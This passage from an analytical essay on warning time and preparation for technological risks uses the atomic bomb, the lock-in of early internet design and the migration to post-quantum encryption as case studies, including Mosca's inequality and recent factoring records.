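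There is further reason to doubt how much the secrecy achieved, because scientists who did not know what to look for could miss the importance of published results. Soviet physicists published the properties of graphite in an American journal in 1940, and Ord finds no sign that the countries that most needed the information noticed it. An American paper of the same year announced the creation of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Soviet scientists recognised the paper's importance only three years later, after their spies had told them about plutonium.

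Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist then serving as an air force lieutenant, searched foreign journals for responses to work on uranium that he had published in 1940. He found none, and noticed that leading physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Ord describes the same inference, from the disappearance of well-known names, but dates it to 1940.

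Flerov knew how eagerly physicists had published on fission in 1939, so he had reason to think that a complete stop was much more likely if there was a secret project, though a casual reader might have concluded that fission had led nowhere. If he had first put the chance of such a project at 20% and thought the silence nine times as likely with one as without, he should have raised his estimate to about 70%. He could not have been certain, because the physicists might have been working on radar. He also could not tell from missing papers how near the Americans were to a bomb.

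Premise 3 requires that a sign reach the people at risk early enough for them to prepare, and that they recognise it and act on it. The measurements of k met much of this requirement inside the American programme, where scientists saw k rise from 0.87 in autumn 1941 to above 1 the following summer, three years before the first bomb. But officials also received a clear sign in the British report and did nothing with it for months.

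Outsiders could not measure k without tons of pure graphite and uranium, and the American government did not tell them the results. They also could not watch for early power stations or small explosions, because the technology had no weak but visible stage. Even an openly run pile would have produced no useful power before it reached the threshold, so secrecy was not the only cause of the failure. But if the Americans had published k, an attentive foreign government would have had about three years' notice.

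A general warning was of little use to Japan. About a hundred researchers worked on its own nuclear programme, so some of its physicists had known for years that a bomb might be possible, but the people of Hiroshima still had no warning. Smyth's report, which included the values of k from 1941 and 1942, came out on 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing.

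## Early decisions that are hard to reverse: the internet

Unlike the atomic bomb, the internet went through a long stage when it was small and harmless and outsiders could watch it. Its forerunner, the ARPANET, linked a few dozen American research sites in 1973 and a few hundred computers ten years later. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for it, and little outside those sites depended on it. At the time, the network was too weak to do much harm.

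The internet's later problems came from choices engineers made because the network was small. They trusted the computers attached to it and gave each one a 32-bit address. Later, they let each network accept routing information from its neighbours without verifying it. These choices were reasonable at the time but became very hard to change. The case therefore bears mainly on premise 4, the claim that acting early would be useless or too burdensome.

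### How a standard becomes locked in

Suppose ten people share a garden with a code on the gate. They can change the code in an afternoon. If ten thousand people share it, some will never hear about the change, so the manager leaves the old code working alongside the new one, and anyone who has stolen the old code can still get in.

Each new user of a shared standard is one more person who will have to switch, so the total cost of changing it rises. The total benefit rises too, because more people would have the better standard. What gets much harder is agreeing to move. Let b be what the new standard is worth to a user once everyone has it, c the cost of switching, and s the share of other users who have already switched. If the standard is worth more the more people share it, in simple proportion, then switching pays only when

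s × b > c.

With b = 100 and c = 40, everyone would gain 60 if they all switched together, but nobody gains by switching until 40% of the others have done so. Ten users can agree on a day to switch, but there is no practical way for billions to do that.

The ARPANET was still small enough for its managers to set one date for every site to change protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. They told the sites to replace the old protocol with a new pair, called TCP/IP, on 1 January 1983. Some sites were late, but the managers could cut them off, a power nobody has had over the whole internet since. The change was finished within months.

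A standard can also last because it is good enough. The economist Paul David made lock-in famous in 1985 with the QWERTY keyboard, which he thought had survived a better rival. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence that the rival was better was poor. To show lock-in, one has to show that there is a better alternative that people would choose if they could all switch at once.

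People who argue from present weakness usually ask when the danger will arrive. If early decisions can become locked in, they also need to ask when those decisions will become hard to change, which can be decades before the danger arrives.

### Trust between computers

In December 1973 Bob Metcalfe, an engineer at Xerox, sent the ARPANET's users a one-page warning titled *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (Metcalfe, 1973). It became RFC 602 in the "Request for Comments" series, which the network's engineers use to circulate proposals and standards. Metcalfe listed three weaknesses. Sites were used to protecting computers with locked doors, so many people still had passwords that were easy to guess. Anyone with the right telephone number could dial into the network without giving a name. And some people enjoyed breaking into systems.

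Metcalfe reported that people had recently crashed at least two major computers under suspicious circumstances, and that two Los Angeles high school students had obtained the master password to a third. He suspected that there were more violations than anyone knew of and that the number was growing.

The engineers who designed TCP/IP had priorities other than security. *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988) lists seven goals in order of importance. The first was that communication should continue when parts of the network failed, and the last was that users should be accountable for the resources they used. In comments added in 2013, Clark noted that the list does not contain the word "security". The paper's discussion of failures also does not hint that someone might cause them on purpose.

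The design kept the machines inside the network simple and left work such as replacing lost data to the computers at each end. This made the network robust and let very different networks join. It also depended on the computers at the ends working properly. Clark wrote that he and his colleagues had anticipated misbehaving computers but had no idea how to think about the problem. Xconomy's *What ARPANET’s History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019) reports that an early proposal to have the network identify the sender of each message won little support.

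Engineers have since repaired part of this by adding encryption on top of TCP/IP. Google reported in October 2025 that 95% to 99% of pages loaded in its Chrome browser used an encrypted connection, up from 30% to 45% in 2015. In terms of the inequality above, s hardly mattered, because a website and a browser can encrypt their traffic without anyone in between changing anything. But encryption only protects data in transit. It doesn't stop whoever runs the other computer from being dishonest, and attackers can still use stolen passwords to pose as legitimate users.

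### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It got in through a debugging command in a mail program, through a bug in a program that showed who was logged in, and by guessing passwords, as Metcalfe had warned. It also got into computers that were set up to accept another computer's users without a password. The worm destroyed no files, but it often infected the same computer repeatedly, and the copies slowed many computers until they were unusable.

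The worm is usually said to have infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet, but nobody counted them. In 1989 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, traced the estimate to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 10% of the computers there had caught the worm, and the estimate applied that share to the network's roughly 60,000 computers, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. Paul Graham, a programmer and friend of Morris's, recalled that someone had guessed both the 60,000 and the 10%. British planners had made a similar mistake when they applied casualty rates from a few raids on London to a whole war.

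Within weeks, DARPA set up a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to attacks and spread word of security flaws. In 1990 a jury convicted Morris under a 1986 computer fraud law. In a 2026 mailing-list discussion among early internet engineers, Greg Skinner recalls that the worm made protocol designers more conscious of security. Brian Carpenter adds that security sections became normal in RFCs from about 1989, but that most were very weak for years. Many authors filled the section with the sentence that gives the discussion its title, *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*.

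The worm led people to fix what each site could fix alone. Sites corrected the faulty programs within days, and from 1995 many replaced the password-free logins with an encrypted alternative. TCP/IP stayed the same, but it was not to blame for the worm, because the faults were in programs that ran on top of it.

### Four billion addresses

Every computer that communicates directly over the internet needs an address. IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol that spread, uses 32-bit addresses, which limits it to 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Vint Cerf, who ran the internet programme at DARPA, chose this length in 1977. Cerf (2019) recalls in *When did "32" bits for IP register as "not enough"?* that engineers had split into three camps, favouring 32 bits, 128 bits and variable-length addresses.

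Cerf had estimated how many addresses the world would need. In remarks quoted in the NANOG mailing list's *IPv4 address length technical design*, he says that he and his colleague Bob Kahn allowed for two national networks in each of 128 countries. Numbering those 256 networks takes 8 bits. The other 24 bits allowed about 16 million computers on each network, which seemed plenty when computers were large, expensive and shared.

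Longer addresses would also have used more of the network's limited capacity. Each packet of data carries two addresses, the sender's and the recipient's, so 128-bit addresses would have added 24 bytes. A packet carrying one typed character is 41 bytes long under IPv4 and would have grown by nearly 60%, on lines that carried only 50 kilobits a second. Variable-length addresses would have saved space, but Clark says that mid-1970s routers, the machines that pass packets on, would have struggled to read them fast enough.

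Cerf also didn't expect the choice of 32-bit addresses to last. He told a 2008 panel, transcribed in DLTJ's *Vint Cerf on the Origins of 32-bit IP Addressing*, that 32 bits was enough for an experiment, and he had expected to design a production version if the experiment worked. Cerf (2009), in *IPv4 address size debate*, admits, "We sort of neglected that step." His plan was a sensible form of "no action yet", but nobody had decided how many computers would have to join before work on the production version began.

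Cerf had at least one chance to reconsider the address length, around 1980, when another engineer privately suggested 64-bit addresses. He thought the change would be too disruptive. Ruizendaal (2019), commenting in the same discussion as Cerf, thinks it would have been about as disruptive as a change the engineers did make in 1981. He suspects that the case for longer addresses did not look strong. If he is right, the address length was not yet locked in, and the obstacle was that few people expected the network to get so big.

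Engineers recognised the problem well before it became urgent. APNIC's *IP addresses through 2025* (2026), an annual review by the registry that hands out addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, dates the study that led to a replacement to about 1992. The study's recommendation, published in 1995, projected that addresses would run out between 2005 and 2011. The central pool ran out in early 2011, within the projected range, so the warning, W, was about 19 years. But the preparation time, P, is already more than 34 years, because the replacement, IPv6, is still not fully in use.

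IPv6 has 128-bit addresses, but a computer that has only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv4. Early adopters therefore had to keep IPv4 running as well, and saved little. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) points out that older providers wanted to get the full return on their IPv4 equipment, while newer ones, such as the Indian mobile company Reliance Jio, could use IPv6 from the start. APNIC reasonably sees this as ordinary commercial behaviour rather than a failure of IPv6, but lock-in consists largely of such behaviour.

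How far the change has got depends on what one counts.

| What is counted | IPv6 share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Users reaching Google | 50.1% | 28 March 2026 |
| Users worldwide, weighted by country | 42% | April 2026 |
| Traffic on China's networks | 34.55% | June 2026 |
| Traffic at the Seattle internet exchange | about 10% | April 2026 |

Ford (2026) reports the Google figure, a record high, in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, along with national shares from 73% in France to 4% in Egypt. APNIC produced the weighted estimate. The Chinese figure comes from a national report summarised by 宫 (2026) in *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿*, which also gives 77% as the share of China's internet users active on IPv6 at the end of 2025. Many people thus have IPv6 while much of their traffic still uses IPv4. Bush (2026) cites the Seattle exchange in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* to argue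 that Google's number mostly reflects people watching YouTube. But exchanges miss much video traffic, because large companies store copies inside providers' own networks. A reader of APNIC's post estimated that the share has grown by about ten percentage points every three years since 2018. At that pace, Google's figure would reach 90% in about 2038.

The address shortage did less damage than the engineers of 1992 had reason to fear, because providers found a way to share addresses. With network address translation, a home router gives each device in a house a private address and shares one public address among them. APNIC estimates that this lets 30 billion devices share about 3 billion public addresses. The drawback is that a device behind such a router can contact a server, but outsiders cannot easily contact the device. Services that require direct connections between users' machines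 therefore need workarounds, and it is impossible to know how many such services were never built.

Newcomers also have to buy addresses from existing holders. *What happened to IP Addresses in 2024?* (Huston, 2025) reports that the price doubled during 2021, peaked at the start of 2022 and then fell by 35%. By October 2025 large blocks sold for under $15 an address, about half the January price, according to CircleID's *IPv4 Address Prices Continue Their Descent, But Demand Remains Resilient*. A block of 65,536 addresses therefore cost a little under a million dollars. Falling prices do not suggest a crisis, and although the 32-bit choice has been a lasting expense and nuisance, it has not so far been a catastrophe.

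### Routes taken on trust

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass this on. Kirk Lougheed of Cisco and Yakov Rekhter of IBM sketched the protocol over lunch at an engineers' meeting in 1989, as Cisco's *Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) napkin* recounts. According to TinyFish's *Why the internet still trusts strangers*, a company newsletter, they meant it as an interim solution at a time when the American backbone had 13 nodes. With so few operators, a false announcement would probably have been a mistake, and someone could have telephoned whoever made it.

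BGP does not itself check whether an announcement is true. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom, trying to block YouTube inside Pakistan, announced that it was the destination for 256 of YouTube's addresses. Routers prefer the announcement that covers the smaller block of addresses, and YouTube had announced a larger one, so the false route spread and much of the world could not reach YouTube for about two hours. Ayuda.la's *RPKI in Latin America* also describes a 2018 case in which attackers redirected traffic meant for Amazon to steal cryptocurrency.

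The main repair is for the holder of a block of addresses to publish a signed record of which network may announce it, and for other networks to drop announcements that conflict with these records. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reports that signed records covered a majority of IPv4 routes for the first time on 1 May 2024. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* puts the share at about two-thirds in 2026. Routers still accept announcements that have no record.

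Checking has spread more slowly than signing. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) explains that signing is low-risk and clearly beneficial, while an operator who starts checking may accidentally drop legitimate traffic. The risk to the operator's own customers is therefore a bigger drawback of checking than the equipment it requires.

The signed records confirm which network a route should end at but not the path to it, so an attacker can still pretend to be a stop on the way to the right network. A newer kind of record addresses this, but APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found that only about 0.5% of networks had one, though the number that did had grown more than sixfold in a year.

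Change can be much faster when few people have to agree. Kentik, a network monitoring company, reports that China published signed records for the vast majority of its routes within weeks, after hardly using them for years. Operators elsewhere had already built the tools, and a few organisations control most of China's routes. Preparation time for a locked-in standard therefore depends heavily on who makes the decision. A forecast based on the average pace of adoption would have missed China's rapid change.

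### Could the designers have done better?

Defenders of the early designers have a strong case, particularly on encryption. In Scientific American's *The creation of the Internet, privacy, and a geek joke*, Cerf says that he began working with the National Security Agency (NSA) on a secure internet in 1975, but the only suitable equipment was classified. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption, which lets two parties communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Cerf regarded their paper as speculative mathematics, and a practical method appeared only as he and his colleagues were settling the protocols. Waiting for it would have delayed a project that had already taken years.

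The government may also have discouraged security mechanisms in TCP/IP. Boing Boing (2002) quotes David Reed, one of the early designers, who had heard that the NSA told DARPA it would look very unfavourably on them. This is hearsay, but it is compatible with Cerf's account, since an agency could help build a secret network for the military while opposing strong encryption on a public one.

Built-in encryption might have stopped the internet from growing. In the 2026 discussion, Skinner suggests that the internet might not have become what it is if the government had controlled its technology as tightly as it controlled encryption. The telephone system was centrally controlled, and Xconomy describes how AT&T fought in the 1940s and 1950s to stop sales of the Hush-A-Phone, a simple attachment that gave callers some privacy. The internet, by contrast, spread partly because people could attach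 new things without asking. TCP/IP also had competitors, including an internationally backed set of protocols with addresses of up to 20 bytes. Those addresses left more room for growth, but that was not enough for the protocols to win. They lost for many reasons, so their defeat doesn't prove that long addresses were fatal.

Early security could also have protected against the wrong threats. Keyed In describes Private Line Interfaces, encryption devices that the military tested on the ARPANET in the 1970s. The devices encrypted messages crossing the shared network but left them exposed between the device and the computer. This suited a military worried about eavesdroppers, but it would not have stopped the Morris worm, which spread between computers that were allowed to connect to each other and could have spread just as well over encrypted lines.

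The defence is weaker for addresses, because longer ones needed no secret equipment and two of the three camps in 1977 wanted something other than 32 bits. According to Cloudmark's *"Father of the Internet" wasn't thinking about attacks*, Cerf has said that he would go back and add both public-key encryption and 128-bit addresses, though he says this knowing that the experiment succeeded. But even if he had given it only a 1% chance of spreading worldwide, longer addresses would still have been worth their cost if changing later was more than a hundred times as expensive, as it surely is when billions of devices must be converted instead of a few hundred. This calculation leaves out the best counterargument, which is that another year of delay might have killed the project.

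A less demanding compromise might have been to leave room for longer addresses later. In the 2009 exchange with Cerf, the engineer Noel Chiappa asks whether anyone considered a format that stated the length of each address, with four bytes as the only length allowed at first. However, spare room in a design is useful only if people use it from the beginning, and programmers might well have written software that assumed four bytes and failed on anything else. IPv4 packets already contain a version number that lets machines tell them from later versions, but it did little to speed up the adoption of IPv6 because the installed machines understood only version 4.

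### Warnings that failed

Metcalfe's 1973 memo looks impressive partly because it turned out well, but his best-known later forecast was wrong. In a December 1995 column in the magazine *InfoWorld*, he predicted that the internet would collapse catastrophically in 1996 and promised to eat his words if it did not. In 1997 he blended the column with some liquid and ate it in front of a conference audience.

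The forecast had some basis. In 1986 the internet suffered a series of congestion collapses, in which computers kept resending lost data and so made the congestion worse. One link in California slowed to about a thousandth of its normal speed. Clark recalled in 2013 that congestion around 1988 threatened the network's ability to work at all. But Van Jacobson and others solved the problem by changing how computers responded to lost data, and sites could install the new software one computer at a time. Growth also strained the network in 1995, but people could still add capacity and improve software without replacing a shared standard.

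The security writer Winn Schwartau spoke of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" before Congress in 1991, and the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in 2012. The phrase suggests one sudden, crippling attack on a country, which has not happened. The harm has instead come from many thefts, frauds and disruptions, some very expensive. The American government put the damage from NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017, at about $10 billion. Those who predicted a Pearl Harbor were right that attackers would exploit insecure networks, but a government that prepared only for a single crippling attack would have neglected most of the actual losses.

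The contents of Metcalfe's warnings might have helped a reader tell the good one from the bad one, but his reputation would not have. In 1973 he named particular weaknesses, described recent break-ins and implied remedies that each site could try immediately, such as better passwords. In 1995 he predicted that the whole network would fail within about a year, which could happen only if every attempt to relieve the pressure on it also failed.

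## Preparation time: quantum computers and encryption

The encryption that protects most web pages relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built such a computer, and existing ones are extremely bad at this task. The danger still matters now, because replacing the encryption takes years and an attacker can copy a message today and read it once the machine exists. Premise 3 can therefore fail here even if quantum computers improve slowly.

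### What public-key encryption protects

Public-key encryption, an idea Diffie and Hellman published in 1976, gives each user a public key that works like an open padlock, which anyone can snap shut but only the owner can unlock. Related mathematics lets the owner sign a message so that others can check who sent it. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) lists web traffic, private messages, software updates, electronic passports and most cryptocurrencies among the things that depend on one common family of these systems.

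In RSA, the best-known system, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers that the owner keeps secret. Anyone who could recover the primes from the product could read the owner's messages and forge the owner's signature. Multiplying two primes is easy, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer reverse the step quickly when the numbers are large. A typical key today is 2,048 bits long, or about 617 decimal digits.

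In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could efficiently find the primes behind an RSA key. Such a computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1, and Shor's algorithm uses them to find a repeating pattern from which the primes can be calculated. A version of the algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve systems, the main alternative to RSA. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) sets out the attack on a 2,048-bit key in a language that lets a computer check every step of the proof. The attack therefore needs no further theoretical discovery, unlike the chain reaction in 1933, but no existing machine can run the algorithm at that size.

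### The factoring records

In 2001 a group at IBM used Shor's algorithm to factor the number 15. According to *Cheating on Quantum Computing Benchmarks* (2025), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, the largest number a quantum computer has legitimately factored is 35. Another tally, *Is RSA broken?* (2026), puts the record at 21.

Researchers have announced much larger numbers, but Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025), in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, showed that these results meant little by matching quantum factorisation records with a 1981 home computer, an abacus and a dog. The dog barked three times, giving a factor of both 15 and 21. Some of the record numbers had prime factors so close together that they were easy to find by searching near the square root. For example, 10,403 has a square root just under 102, and its factors are 101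 and 103. The rules for making RSA keys exclude such numbers. In other cases, researchers had first used an ordinary computer to turn the problem into a much easier one.

Gutmann and Neuhaus's paper is good evidence that nobody should cite these records as progress towards breaking encryption. There may still have been progress, because the size of the number factored is a poor measure of it. Going from 15 to 35 added two bits in 24 years. Engineers don't expect progress to continue at that rate, which would take about 24,500 years to reach 2,048 bits.

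The reason is that qubits make errors. If each operation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, a run of 1,000 operations finishes without an error about 37% of the time, and a run of 10,000 does so about once in 22,000 attempts. Breaking a 2,048-bit key takes about 340 billion operations in the simplified example in *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026). No machine could do that without correcting its errors along the way.

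Engineers correct errors by combining many physical qubits into a single, more reliable logical qubit. If the physical qubits are too error-prone, adding more makes the logical qubit less reliable. Once their error rate is below a threshold, the logical error rate falls exponentially as the logical qubit gets wider, while the number of physical qubits grows only with the square of the width. In the simplified example, the attack needs 4,096 logical qubits, each made of 729 physical ones, for a total of about 3 million physical qubits.

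A laboratory could therefore make great progress on error rates while its factoring record stayed at 21, much as Fermi's group could raise k towards 1 without producing useful power. In 2024 Google reported a logical qubit whose error rate roughly halved with each increase in its size, a far more important sign of progress than any factored number. The sceptics would have a better case if they cited the number of reliable logical qubits, which is still far below what an attack needs. This shortfall is some evidence that the danger is not imminent.

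### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca offered a way to decide whether such a shortfall makes it safe to wait. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems which must keep data secret for a long time need to change earliest. His rule uses three numbers:

- x is how many years the data must stay secret.
- y is how many years it takes to change the systems that protect them.
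- z is how many years remain until somebody has a machine that can break the old encryption.

There is a problem if

x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to replace its encryption, and expects a quantum computer that can break the old encryption in 15 years. Then x + y = 18, which is more than 15. If the hospital starts now, it will still be sending some records under the old encryption in year 7. Those records must stay secret until year 17, but an attacker who has stored them can read them in year 15. The same problem affects any record sent under the old encryption between years 5 and 8.

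Changing any one of the numbers can reverse the verdict.

| x | y | z | x + y | Result if work starts now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 15 | 18 | Data from the last 3 years of the change are exposed |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | 12 | Safe, with 3 years to spare |
| 10 | 4 | 15 | 14 | Safe, with 1 year to spare |
| 10 | 8 | 20 | 18 | Safe, with 2 years to spare |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 18 | All data from the 8 years of the change are exposed, and so are data from the year before |

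Data sent today are already exposed only if x alone exceeds z, as in the last row, although people often summarise the inequality by saying that some data are already exposed. In the first row, the hospital's current records are safe, but at the usual pace of change it can no longer protect all its future ones. Today's quantum computers could be equally weak in both rows.

In premise 3's terms, z is the distance and y is the preparation time. For secrets, the warning has to be at least x + y, not just y, because a quantum computer can harm people by decrypting messages they sent years before it existed. This assumes that somebody is storing the messages. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA says adversaries are already doing so.

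Preparation takes a long time because so many other systems depend on encryption. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* contrasts a failure of encryption with a software bug, which engineers can patch once they find it. If the encryption itself fails and no replacement is ready, developing one generally takes years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American standards for encryption, asked for proposals for quantum-resistant systems in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. Choosing the new systems took those eight years, and most organisations had not yet begun to install them.

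### How the required machine has shrunk

Estimates of z usually start from how fast quantum computers are growing, but z also depends on how large a machine the attack needs, and the estimated size has fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to under a million qubits on similar hardware, partly by letting the attack run for up to a week.

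Later estimates are even lower, but they assume other kinds of hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) considers machines whose qubits are single atoms. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses a superconducting design that suppresses one of the two main types of error, and its central estimate assumes that errors of that type never occur.

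| Estimate for a 2,048-bit key | Type of qubit | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Superconducting | 20 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | Superconducting | under 1 million |
| March 2026 | Atoms | about 67,000 to 102,000 |
| October 2026 | Cat qubits | about 23,000 |

The first two rows of the table involve similar hardware, so comparing them is fairer than relying on the table's apparent fall of nearly 900-fold in seven years. Between those two rows, the requirement fell at least 20-fold in six years, halving about every 17 months without any improvement to the machines. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys and easier to attack. Babbush and colleagues estimate that fewer than half a million superconducting qubits could break one in minutes, nearly a 20-fold reduction on earlier work.

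Suppose the best machine has 1,000 good enough qubits and this number doubles every year. It would take about 14 years to reach 20 million, but only about 10 to reach a million. Someone who tracked the hardware perfectly but kept using the 2019 target of 20 million would overestimate the wait by more than four years. These targets are calculations on paper, and nobody knows whether engineers can build machines with the error rates the calculations assume. A lower target shortens the wait only if the hardware also keeps improving.

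An intermediate milestone might not give much warning either. The October 2026 estimate proposes as a benchmark an easier problem, with 512-bit numbers, that would take about 6,700 cat qubits to solve. If machines doubled every year, they would grow from 6,700 to 23,000 qubits in less than two years, and a hospital that waited for the benchmark would have under a quarter of the eight years it needed.

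Outsiders may also see less of this progress in future. Babbush and colleagues published their estimates with a cryptographic proof that the attack circuits exist, but withheld the circuits. They think it is now prudent to stop publishing the details of better attacks, while still publishing how large a machine the attacks need. This approach is more informative than the silence of American physicists in 1940. But a government that built a capable machine would have strong reasons to keep it secret. The University of Waterloo's *What is quantum-safe security?* warns that the public may not learn of the decisive advances until it is too late.

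### The official dates

Governments have set deadlines for moving to post-quantum encryption, which runs on ordinary computers but is designed to resist quantum ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* gives the dates that a June 2026 order set for the most important US federal systems. Matishak and Martin give the date for the rest, and *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) gives the British deadline.

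| Systems | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Most important US federal systems, for agreeing secret keys | End of 2030 |
| Most important US federal systems, for signatures | End of 2031 |
| Remaining US federal systems | 2035 |
| Highest-priority British systems | End of 2030 |

It makes sense to change key agreement before signatures. An attacker who breaks a key agreement in 2040 can read a conversation recorded in 2029, but usually can't use a signature forged in 2040 to log in to a system as it was in 2029. So x is close to zero for most signatures. Exceptions include the signatures that some devices use to check software updates, because those devices may be in service for decades and their makers may have no way to replace the keys.

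Mosca's inequality can also test the deadlines. Data that agencies send at the end of 2030 and must keep secret for ten years are safe only if nobody has a capable machine before the end of 2040. If a system doesn't switch encryption until 2035, the same ten years of secrecy require that no such machine exist before 2045. Someone who expects the machine in 15 years, around the end of 2041, should therefore consider the 2030 deadline just about adequate and the 2035 deadline too late for long-lived secrets.

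Some of the change has gone faster. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Martin and other journalists that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Large companies can update browsers and servers automatically, but a hospital scanner or a power station may need new equipment. The NSA warns that equipment bought now without the new protection might have to be replaced later, the same kind of lock-in that kept IPv4 in use.

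### Objections to changing early

Nobody knows z, so the inequality can't give a certain answer, but a rough probability is often enough. In April 2015 Mosca put the chance of a quantum computer breaking some fundamental public-key system at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031, according to Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?*. An organisation that accepted those odds in 2015, with x = 10 and y = 8, needed the old encryption to hold until 2033, so it should have thought failure more likely than not.

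No public break by a quantum computer has occurred so far, which is what Mosca thought likely. If his odds were right and 2026 ends without one, the chance of a break by 2031 falls from 50% to about 42%. Eleven years without a break are therefore fairly weak evidence that the danger is further off. A sceptic who started with much lower odds could reasonably decide to wait, provided the data were not very sensitive.

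Another objection is that hurried change brings its own flaws. This objection is stronger than advocates of early action sometimes admit, because the new systems have been tested less than RSA. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that had survived several rounds of NIST's selection, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. An organisation that had rushed to rely on SIKE alone would have been open to attack immediately, while the quantum threat to RSA was still distant.

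The objection gained support in November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic released results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main new standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes a theoretical quantum attack on the structured type of lattice that the standards use. The attack poses no practical danger at present. It would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, and older attacks on the standards, which are also impractical, need much less computation. But it revealed a weakness in how security grows when the lattices are scaled up in one particular way, and CIRG expects people to improve the attack.

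CIRG still recommends continuing the change, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources. To limit the risk, it encourages hybrids, which combine systems based on different mathematics, and designs that let engineers replace one system quickly. In a well-made hybrid for secrecy, an attacker has to break both parts. If each part had an independent 5% chance of failing while the data needed protection, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. Hybrids use more computing and bandwidth, but they mostly resolve the worry about untested mathematics. They protect less against ordinary programming mistakes, which are more likely in a rushed project.

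Many data lose their value quickly. A card number that expires in three years has x = 3, so with y = 8 and z = 15 its owner has four years to spare. A bank could sensibly protect its long-term records first and leave such data until later. This is a reason to apply the inequality to each kind of data separately, but it does not reduce the risk to medical histories or diplomatic cables that will still matter in 2045.

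At the other extreme, some systems can't change at all. Babbush and colleagues point to about 1.7 million bitcoins behind an early type of lock that reveals the public key. Only an owner with the private key can move coins to a safer lock, and many of these owners have lost their keys or abandoned the coins. For those coins, y is in effect infinite, so no value of z is large enough.

### The threats of 2026

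The debate about z was mostly about quantum computers, but two advances in factoring in 2026 came from people using AI agents and ordinary hardware. On 3 September, *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reported Eric Lu's announcement that day that he had factored RSA-260, a challenge number of 260 digits, or 862 bits. The public record for these numbers had been 829 bits since 2020. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the company's AI model Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*).

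These records don't threaten current 2,048-bit keys. *Is RSA broken?* attributes them to faster engineering without new mathematics, and estimates that a 2,048-bit key is still about 35 billion times harder to break than the 896-bit one. If computing power doubled every year, closing that gap would take 35 years. But some old equipment still uses 1,024-bit keys. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports Weis's view that many organisations with large data centres could now break those. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that agents working with cryptographers lowered the cost further in November.

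The 35-year figure assumes that nobody finds a better method. A joint announcement by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI on 5 December gives reason to be careful with such assumptions. The companies said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the American government. They did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

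Three days earlier the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards, which caused some alarm. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, was more worried. In a post quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but he would not say whether exploiting it requires a quantum computer.

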